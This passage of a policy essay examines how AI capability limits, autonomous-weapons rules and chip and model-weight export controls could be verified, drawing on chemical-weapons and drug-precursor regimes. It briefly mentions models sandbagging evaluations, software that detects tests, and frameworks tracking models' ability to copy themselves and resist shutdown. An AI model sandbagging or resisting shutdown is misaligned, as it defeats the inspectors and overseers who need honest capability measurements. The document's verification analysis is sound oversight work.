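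A general index also can't show whether a model has a particular dangerous skill. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the set, even though they were better overall. Two models could both score 140 while only one could help a novice with a weapon. An index is more useful for choosing which models to test closely, which is how compute thresholds are used now. It would at least be a better filter than compute for a small model with unusually good training.

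### Safety margins and full access

Supporters can accept most of these problems and still defend capability thresholds. Tests can reliably show that an ability is present, so inspectors could enforce a rule that applies as soon as anyone demonstrates the ability. A developer couldn't plausibly dispute a recording of its model completing a 20-hour network attack.

The rule could include a safety margin for abilities that tests have not demonstrated. Suppose a treaty applies extra precautions to any model that can complete 14-hour hacking tasks. A tester limited to 2.5 million tokens per task could apply the precautions to models that complete 2-hour tasks, since AISI's figures suggest that the same models would reach 14 hours with a bigger budget. If testers came only once a year, they would need a further margin for models released between visits. AISI has estimated that time horizons at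 the smaller budget double every 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year, so the trigger would fall to about 20 minutes.

A margin that wide would include many models that pose no particular danger. This is tolerable if the extra precautions impose little burden, such as better security for the weights or a filter on dangerous requests, but banning those models would be very hard to defend.

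Anthropic has already applied a margin of this kind. According to *CB Threat Models*, it judged that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had "likely" crossed the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and applied safeguards without waiting for certainty. A margin is harder to set for the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Testers can compare a novice's progress with the known steps towards an existing weapon, but a novel weapon has no known steps. The treaties would also forbid anyone from completing one as a test.

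Governments could also give inspectors more access than METR has had. Inspectors could run their own tests at any budget if they had the weights, plenty of computing power and permission to turn off safeguards. If they were also allowed to train a copy of the model, they could counter a good deal of sandbagging. A treaty could also require access to every model's full written reasoning, which Souly and colleagues had for the Claude models they tested but not for GPT-5.

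Some of this is already happening voluntarily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents they used internally. Except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information from the companies was important to METR's conclusions. Anthropic goes further in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, promising to embed evaluators from several outside organisations with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

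Full access would be a bigger step between rival governments. An inspector who can copy the weights can take away the whole product, while a chemical inspector leaves with a few grams at most. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help competitors, and the US or Chinese government would presumably be at least as cautious. Baker and colleagues propose checking training records inside a secure data centre that both sides control, and testing models there would protect the weights. The results would still be sensitive, because a detailed report on what a model can do to a power grid would interest the side without the model.

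Even with full access, inspectors could more easily confirm that a model is above a threshold than that it is below one. Treaty drafters could allow for this by presuming that every model above a certain amount of training compute has the dangerous ability, much as EU law presumes systemic risk. The developer would then have to prove that its model lacks the ability, and 50 failed attempts at a task wouldn't be enough. In practice, most leading models would stay under the stricter rules indefinitely.

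## Autonomy as the controlled property

Rules could limit how much a system does without a person, rather than what it can do. This property is usually called autonomy, but the word has two meanings. In weapons law, a weapon is autonomous if it chooses a target and attacks it without further human action, as a simple drone that dives at any radar signal does. In AI companies' safety frameworks, autonomy is the amount of work a model can do by itself, so a model that can run a research project for a week is autonomous even if it has no connection to weapons.

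### Weapons that choose their targets

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated", it can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. To engage a target is to attack it. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a second computer that approved the first one's choices presumably wouldn't count as an operator. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's wording while the term has no agreed meaning.

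The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which is separate from the CWC and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its expert group adopted a report with a definition much like the American one. The definition covers a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

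Delegates argued for two years over which verbs to use. The November 2024 wording was "identify and/or select, and engage", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) argues that the group should drop it again, because people and machines share the tasks of identifying and selecting targets. An officer can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but a weapon that finds its own targets must determine whether a particular vehicle is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

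The word "capable" may matter more to an inspector. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but did not adopt them. The CWC's purpose rule, by contrast, depends on what the owner intends.

A definition based on capability means inspectors don't have to judge intentions, but it covers a lot of equipment. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that they be "operating together". EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the components involved can change from one attack to the next, so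 it may be impossible to say in advance which ones make up the weapon.

### Models that work alone

AI companies mostly describe autonomy by comparison with their own staff. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a threshold for models that help OpenAI's research as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. A higher threshold covers fully automated AI research. The framework also lists areas for further study, including a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy included a test of whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company.

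An outside inspector would struggle with these comparisons, because they depend on how good the company's researchers are and how it organises their work. METR's time horizon comes closer to a unit of measurement. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

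A simplified version of the curve is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours, the model should complete 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks. The hours measure human work, so the model itself might finish a 16-hour task much sooner.

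AISI's time horizons use an 80 per cent success rate instead. METR has already run short of tasks hard enough for the strongest models, so a treaty limit set above what current models can do would probably need tests that don't exist yet.

A time horizon also measures only how much a model could do alone, which may be very different from how much its operator lets it do. One company might have a model with a 16-hour horizon but stop it every ten minutes to check its work, while another leaves a weaker model running unattended for a week.

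### A gun, a drone and a coding agent

Suppose a gun on a warship detects incoming missiles and fires at them unless its operator presses a veto button. It is autonomous under the American definition, because it can fire without the operator doing anything. The UN definition also covers it if its fire can kill someone. The veto gives the operator some control, but perhaps not much. If the gun first detects a missile 7 kilometres away, travelling at 700 metres a second, and has to fire before it comes within 2 kilometres, the operator has about seven seconds to decide.

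Inspectors could confirm that the button for stopping the gun from firing works, and could time the operators in a drill, but they couldn't tell whether anyone would be watching the screen overnight. A gun that fires only when its operator approves might look identical and differ only in one setting.

A drone that loses its radio link is a harder case. Whether a person or the drone selected the target depends on whether the operator had already picked out a particular truck or the drone was still searching and attacked one it found by itself. The chair of the UN group drew a similar distinction between a particular formation that military personnel have identified and a class of targets from which the system selects. But a drone that can also find targets by itself probably falls under the UN definition, because of the word "capable", even when its operator chooses every target.

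Under American policy, a weapon that can't complete an attack within its set limits must stop or get further input from its operator, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Without a radio link, it can only stop. Inspectors could test this by cutting a drone's link on a firing range and watching what it does. They would learn only how the software installed that day behaves, and only if the drone had not been programmed to detect the range, as Volkswagen's cars were programmed to detect emissions tests.

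Neither weapons definition applies to a coding agent that asks its employer for permission once a day. The agent's time horizon doesn't measure how closely it is supervised, because it would be the same if the agent asked every minute. An inspector could read the log of requests and approvals, but might not learn much from it. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 8,640 a day, so a supervisor who spends an hour reviewing them has less than half a second for each.

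### Changes after the inspector leaves

Inspectors can count 500 drones in a warehouse about as easily as they count drums of chemicals. But a software update could raise the number that can attack without approval from zero on the day of the visit to 500 the next morning. Nobody has to buy, move or rebuild anything, so a material balance would not reveal the change, and someone could reverse it before the next visit. The coding agent's employer can make a similar change in a few minutes by turning off the daily request for permission.

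Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of a weapon's software and check it again a year later. A match would prove that the software was the same on both visits, but not that it stayed the same in between. Inspectors would also need to examine or test the software thoroughly to know what it did. Türkiye told the UN group that nothing in its report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. It also said that human control does not have to mean constant direct control. Russia wants states to decide for themselves what form human control takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a record of a preparatory meeting in September.

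The report also lost language that might have helped inspectors. A June 2026 draft required a weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version left out all four requirements, along with references to design and development, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Losing traceability probably hurts verification most, because inspectors who can't trace how a weapon reached a decision can't tell whether a person took part.

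### Records of human decisions

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed keeping tamper-evident records of the human decisions behind attacks. The state would have to show what its people had done, which would spare inspectors from having to work out what a weapon could do.

Such a record might contain the picture the operator saw, the operator's identity, the approval and the time of each step. The armed forces could keep the record secret and send inspectors only its digital fingerprint soon after the attack, just as data centre operators could send fingerprints of their network traffic. That would prevent the state from rewriting the record after learning which attack was in dispute.

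Inspectors could check whether the records were accurate more easily than whether they were complete. If a state carried out 1,000 attacks and recorded only 990, inspectors could sample the 990 for years without finding a problem. They would have to learn about the other ten from wreckage, satellite images or witnesses, and then ask for records that the state could not produce. A state could also have a soldier approve every target without looking. Timestamps would help a little, since an operator who approved 60 targets in a minute can't have considered them all properly.

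Records would work best if the weapon physically could not fire without an operator's signal. An electronic lock between the computer and the trigger could enforce this, and inspectors could seal the lock as they seal containers. But a drone with such a lock becomes useless when an enemy jams its radio, and the ability to keep working under jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute calls returning each decision to a human operationally self-defeating because it slows the attack.

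### Rules on use

A treaty could restrict how states use autonomous weapons without limiting how many they own. Most of the UN group's work takes this approach. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the group has since replaced, prohibits attacks with these weapons if their users can't anticipate and limit the effects as the laws of war require. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems, and GGE for the group of governmental experts.)

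The draft also has a rule on possession that resembles the CWC's treatment of Schedule 1 chemicals. States should not make or acquire weapons that can't be used lawfully, but may keep the minimum number they need for training and for developing countermeasures. Unlike the CWC, the draft does not provide for declarations or inspections. States would investigate possible violations through internal procedures.

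A rule on use still works if a weapon's software changes, because investigators look at what the weapon did. They can establish that a missile hit a hospital, whoever or whatever chose the target. Proving that no person approved the attack is much harder, because the explosion leaves the same crater either way. By contrast, OPCW experts could confirm the presence of CS in Ukraine from battlefield samples.

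### Limits that inspectors can measure

The 2025 draft also suggests restricting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out autonomously. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports similar restrictions. It argues that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, that they can do this only before activating an autonomous weapon, and that strict limits would make that judgement realistic. The Lieber Institute disagrees, arguing that nobody can verify that a particular object is a lawful target before the weapon has found it.

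The limits may be useful for inspection even if they don't settle the legal argument. Each has a physical side that inspectors could measure and a software side that a state could change later:

| Limit | What inspectors could measure | What software could change |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Fuel or battery capacity | Any shorter time limit |
| Area | Maximum range | Any boundary within that range |
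| Target type | What the sensors can detect | Which detected objects count as targets |
| Number of attacks | Number of warheads | How many it can use without asking |

A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes covers 50 kilometres. If its camera sees a strip 1 kilometre wide, it can search at most 50 square kilometres on one battery. With enough fuel for five hours, it could search up to 500 square kilometres. An inspector can check a fuel tank much more easily than a decision process, and installing a larger tank takes longer than installing a software update.

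How much an inspector can learn about a weapon's target restrictions from its hardware depends heavily on the sensor, as two Israeli weapons described by the Lieber Institute show. Harpy circles an area looking for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives at a match. It breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. Harpy can't home in on a soldier with a rifle, because the soldier isn't transmitting a radar signal. An inspector could confirm this from the hardware, but not that the library excludes radars at civilian airports. SPICE-250 has a mode in which it learns what types of target look like and searches for them with a camera-like sensor, so the restriction on its targets is mostly in the software.

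The physical limits also have to be tight enough to matter. A weapon with a range of 500 kilometres could still attack over a huge area, and although a cheap drone with one warhead carries out only one attack, an army can launch thousands of them. These limits would therefore suit a ban on certain kinds of weapon better than a general promise of human control.

For AI models, the nearest equivalents are limits on how many copies of an agent run at once, how long they run between approvals, and which outside systems they can reach. The number of copies is the easiest to check, because each copy needs chips and inspectors may already have records of those. Checking the other two limits depends on software and the operator's logs.

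### What governments said in November 2026

Members of the conventional weapons treaty met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the expert group's report. They work by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the final morning, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding. Russia still objected. An hour and a half later, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

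According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", but it is hard to see it as one for inspectors, because it creates no new obligation to inspect.

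China says it supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains that this instrument would ban weapons that lack meaningful human involvement but could still allow supervised ones. A veto button might be enough to make a warship's gun acceptable.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control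 of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Although the compact aims for independent checks, neither it nor the Shenzhen statements include a method for checking that a human is in control. The compact's negotiators would still have to decide whether approving 8,640 actions in an hour counts as oversight.

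## End-use declarations for something that can be copied

A state can change how it uses a drone or a coding agent as soon as the inspectors leave. A treaty could therefore control who obtains the technology and require recipients to declare what it is for. Governments already do this with chemicals, and some of the rules still apply after the sale.

### Rules that follow a chemical

The CWC's trade rules are strictest for Schedule 1 chemicals. A member state can transfer them only to another member, which must not pass them on to a third country. Under the treaty's verification annex, both governments also declare the transfer in their annual reports, with the quantity, recipient and purpose.

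Since April 2000, the treaty has also banned trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, note exceptions for products that contain little of the chemical and for consumer goods packaged for retail sale.

Schedule 3 chemicals can go to a non-member if its government provides an end-use certificate, which has to state:

- that the recipients will use the chemicals only for purposes the CWC allows
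- that nobody will transfer them again
- their types and quantities
- their end uses
- the names and addresses of the end users.

Few shipments need a certificate, because Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members outside the treaty. For trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between treaty members, the OPCW relies on matching export and import declarations. When the figures disagree, it writes to both states and encourages them to review their data together. Sometimes the cause is only a clerical error or confusion over units of weight. The comparison is slow, because a shipment that leaves in early January doesn't have to be declared until the end of March the following year.

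### Notice before shipment

Drug control has a faster system. Before a shipment of a listed precursor leaves, the exporting government can notify the importing government, which can check that the buyer is genuine and has a use for that much of the chemical. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the UN drug conventions, has run an online system for these notices since 2006.

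According to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), governments send 30,000 to 35,000 notices a year. They have viewed 85 per cent of the roughly 500,000 sent so far, leaving about 75,000 unread. Governments also estimate how much of certain precursors their industries legitimately need each year. If a country needs 2 tonnes and a trader there orders 10, the exporter has reason to ask questions before the chemical leaves. In 2025 the notices helped stop 3 tonnes of a fentanyl precursor from reaching criminals, enough to make at least 1.4 tonnes of fentanyl.

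In 2022 the INCB added a voluntary version for chemicals that are not on the convention's tables. In 2024 the voluntary version tracked more than 136,000 tonnes, over four times the tonnage of listed chemicals in the main system, though the main system also covered a large volume of liquids.

A false statement about a chemical's end use can be discovered because the chemical has to go somewhere. Ten tonnes of precursor declared for making ink need a lorry, a storeroom and a factory that turns them into ink. If a drug laboratory gets them instead, the factory's material balance no longer adds up. The laboratory will also use up its ten tonnes and have to order more, which gives the authorities another chance to notice.

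### Chips as the precursor

A precursor has legitimate uses, is necessary for making something dangerous, and is used up in the process. AI chips meet the first two conditions, but they are not used up. A chip is more like a reaction vessel, which can make a paint additive one month and something dangerous the next. The 1988 drug convention treats equipment separately from precursors and much more loosely, leaving governments to take whatever measures they "deem appropriate" to prevent its diversion.

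A buyer has to keep a promise about a tonne of precursor only until it is used up, but a promise about a chip has to be kept for years, because a chip used for a year to forecast the weather can still be used to help train a banned model.

In other respects, chips suit end-use rules well. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) explains. Even outsiders can estimate how many chips a supplier ships. Epoch AI puts shipments of one family of AI chips, Broadcom's TPUs, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

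### The American rules in December 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who needs a licence. BIS confirmed in guidance, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarised in 2026, that a company headquartered in China needs a licence even if it receives the chips elsewhere.

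In January 2026 BIS began to consider exports of some less advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse. The conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) resemble a long end-use certificate. Among other things, the exporter must:

- certify that the sale doesn't break the rules on military users and uses
- list any remote users in China and seven other places, or whose parent companies are based there
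- show that the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users out
- have an independent American laboratory test a sample of the chips, chosen by the laboratory.

Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number of the same chips sold for use in the United States. This cap protects American supply, regardless of how the buyer will use the chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

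A company doesn't need to import chips to use them, though. In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. They planned to take the models back to China, according to Fortune (2025), which cited the Wall Street Journal.

BIS (2026) says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing to these companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires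 licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American-owned buyers.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 760 of them would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for training compute. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay below 12 million units by dividing the work between connected buildings.

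The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre in Brazil buys chips for local customers and then transfers them to serve a large Chinese customer, the transfer needs a licence, even if the person holding the chips had no part in the original sale. On paper, this deals with the problem that chips are not used up. In practice, the requirement depends on what the parties know about the customer, and some customers will lie.

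### Finding the chips again

A location check could test part of the buyer's declaration. Suppose a trusted computer in Kuala Lumpur sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 600 kilometres in total, because nothing is faster than light. The chip is therefore within 300 kilometres of the computer, too close to be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away.

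The owner can delay a chip's response, which makes the chip seem further away than it is, but can't make the response arrive sooner. The method relies on nobody extracting the key. A chip that stops responding may be broken or on a ship, so someone has to go and look. The location check would have found nothing wrong in the Malaysian case, because the chips stayed where they were.

Evidence on smuggling suggests that present controls miss many chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had taken chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. If the chips were all in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than five days.

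The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations cover chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, but most of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

In one of these cases, Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Unlike chemicals, chips aren't lost to evaporation or residue in pipes, so a shortfall of about 50,000 can't be measurement error. But it doesn't prove smuggling, since the missing chips could be somewhere Nvidia didn't look.

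In another case, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia equipment to a front company that passed servers on to China. The prosecutors allege that the front company lacked the capacity to store or use what it was buying. An estimate of its legitimate needs, like the ones governments make for drug precursors, might have raised suspicions earlier.

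Visits by the seller can fail too. Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation of one $120 million order because of its size, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

Trade figures offer another check, as they do for chemicals. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap was visible because selling these chips is legal in China, so China had little reason to hide the imports. If a treaty banned the trade, a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to falsify its figures.

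Investigators have other records to work with. C4ADS (2026), a research group, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including direct purchases by universities. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes prosecutions involving relabelled goods and companies that looked legitimate. Fortune (2025) reported that after the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Malaysia's trade minister said the aim was to ensure servers did not "suddenly move to another ship".

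### Weights as the precursor

Model weights are closer to what governments worry about, but an end-use certificate for them would be almost impossible to check. Copying uses nothing up, so inspectors can't compare the amount received with the amount used, and a buyer can make more copies without placing another order.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a US export control on the non-public weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights. American law now regulates who can rent a large number of chips more closely than who can receive a model trained on them.

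A developer could mark each buyer's copy of the model differently, as film studios do with the discs they send to reviewers. If a copy appeared where it shouldn't, the developer would know which buyer to ask. But somebody has to find the copy first, and further training might remove the mark.

It would be better to encrypt the weights so that they run only on particular chips. A stolen file would then be useless without hardware that inspectors can count, though this works only if a determined government can't break into the chips.

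### Access as the precursor

A developer can also keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet. A chemical supplier can't see how a precursor is used after it ships, but a developer that hosts its own model receives every request, can keep a log and can close the account. Customer checks can therefore work as an end-use declaration that the developer keeps testing by comparing the customer's requests with their stated purpose.

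Banks call such checks "know your customer", and BIS already requires them from Chinese buyers that rent out the chips covered by its January rule. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using computing power without such a scheme. A company that rents out chips can see who is paying and how many hours they use, but not necessarily what the chips are calculating, so it may know much less than a company that hosts a model.

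Checking many customers produces many false alarms. Suppose a developer has a million business customers and 100 of them have lied about their purpose. If its checks flag 90 per cent of the liars and 1 per cent of everyone else, they flag 90 liars and about 10,000 honest customers. The developer would have to investigate more than a hundred accounts for each liar it found. That might be practical if each investigation takes ten minutes, but not if it needs a site visit.

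Hosting a model doesn't fully stop its abilities from spreading, because a customer may be able to train a smaller model on its answers. An inspector also has to trust the developer's log of requests. A government laboratory that runs a model for its own use is both supplier and customer, and nobody else sees its requests.

### A model sold for drug discovery

Suppose a pharmaceutical company buys a general-purpose model to look for new medicines and signs a certificate with the same five items as the one for Schedule 3 chemicals. How much the developer can check depends on whether it hands over the weights.

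| Item on the certificate | If the company has the weights | If the developer hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses only | The developer sees nothing after delivery | The developer can review requests |
| No onward transfer | Copying leaves no trace at the developer | The company might share its account, but unusual activity may show |
| Type and quantity | The type is clear, but the number of copies is not | The developer can measure use exactly |
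| End use | The developer has only the company's word | The developer can compare requests with the stated use |
| End user | The developer knows who took delivery | The developer can check again at any time |

Hosting is clearly better, but the log can be hard to interpret. Honest drug developers constantly ask which molecules are toxic so they can avoid them, and someone looking for a poison would ask many of the same questions. The quantity of a chemical can help separate the two, as with the hospital's saxitoxin, but the number of requests to a model may not, because a pharmaceutical company might make millions of legitimate requests while a poisoner might need only a few dozen.

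The developer can still ask a customer to explain, restrict the most sensitive answers to organisations it has vetted carefully, or close the account. These measures are useful, but none is available once the customer has downloaded the model.

### After an open-weight release

An open-weight model has no buyer to sign a certificate. The developer can publish a licence that forbids certain uses, but it doesn't know who has the file and can't take it back.

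Anyone can download, copy and modify many advanced models, as AI Frontiers notes, and companies have commercial reasons to make theirs widely available. Airbnb relied heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025.

A government could ban certain open-weight models from its contractors' work and from sensitive infrastructure. This might work reasonably well because the government can already audit those users. It would not stop a private group from running the same models on its own computers.

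Chip controls don't help much with small users either. The 200-gigabyte model from the earlier example would fit on three H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, or perhaps four to leave some memory free. The American threshold for remote use is about 200 times higher. To control what a single copy can do, governments would have to act before the developer releases the weights.

### Are chips like uranium?

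*Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), a TIME commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that governments can control AI by controlling chips. It compares chips to weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, which international institutions control. Thirty-two countries operate nuclear power plants, but only nine have nuclear weapons. The most advanced AI models likewise need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are difficult to make and come from a tightly controlled supply chain. The commentary proposes controls ranging from the machines that make chips to the trained models.

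AI Frontiers published an article challenging the nuclear comparison, arguing that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold uranium. Chipmaking is only temporarily concentrated in a few companies, smugglers already get around the controls, and better training methods let developers use fewer chips. If open-weight models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will also have less reason to stockpile restricted chips. The article adds that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while the advantage from AI increases gradually with performance.

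The CNAS commentary is more convincing about training the largest models, where developers still need a great many chips. Its case for also controlling trained models is much weaker, because inspectors can't count the copies of a file the way they can weigh plutonium.

The article in AI Frontiers is right that chip controls mostly create a delay, which can be valuable to a government trying to stay ahead of a rival. But verification requires much better accounting of chips than a delay does. About 800 H100s could reach the EU's threshold in a year, and Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers took into China is more than 800 times that number. A treaty might do better than the American rules because China would have agreed to help enforce it, but it would also have to account for the chips that are already missing.

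## Proposals for an AI inspectorate and the case against them

No international body currently has the authority to do that accounting. As Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, the OPCW knows a great deal about chemical weapons but can't make a company in San Francisco submit its model tests for review. Sofi proposes requiring AI companies to send their tests for weapons-related abilities to an outside body with the expertise to assess them. This would make declarations compulsory but wouldn't provide inspectors to check them.

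Other proposals copy whole institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows two from nuclear control. An International AI Agency would monitor national regulation, and a Secure Chips Agreement would be modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit any project above a compute threshold. The network could pause a project if it found the risks unacceptable, whereas OPCW inspectors can only report what they find at a plant. Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW until 2018, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before and must do so again for AI.

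### A new OPCW with more sensors

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari start from the record of past treaties, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In the database, the members of two-state treaties inspect each other 95 per cent of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Mutual inspection would be unmanageable in a treaty as large as the CWC, whose 193 members would make 37,056 combinations of inspector and host. Treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for treaties between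 two states. Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that resembles the OPCW, especially in how it works with industry. Its monitoring would be closer to that of the nuclear test ban organisation, which has 337 facilities around the world. An AI monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any data companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member asked. A suspicious pattern of computing could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

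The automatic trigger is the best idea in the proposal, because it removes a major reason nobody has used the CWC's challenge inspections. But it needs careful calibration. If the network monitors 500 data centres and each produces a false alarm every 100 months, inspectors would make 60 unnecessary visits a year, which a body the size of the OPCW could manage. If each produces one every 100 days, they would make about 1,800.

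The database also contains ten clauses that forbid states from interfering with each other's satellites and similar monitoring, and seven that prohibit concealment. All are in treaties between two states. Putting such clauses in an AI treaty with many members would be new, but it would protect the satellite images that inspectors need to find data centres.

### A treaty against superintelligence

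The most restrictive design is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the draft, expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and would have ruled out the 180-billion-parameter Falcon model from 2023.

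MIRI models the agency's structure on the OPCW, including the names of its three main bodies, and takes its voting procedures from the IAEA. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would probably not be able to join, so MIRI suggests that it could accept inspections through a separate agreement. Taiwan already has such an agreement with the IAEA and the United States for its nuclear facilities.

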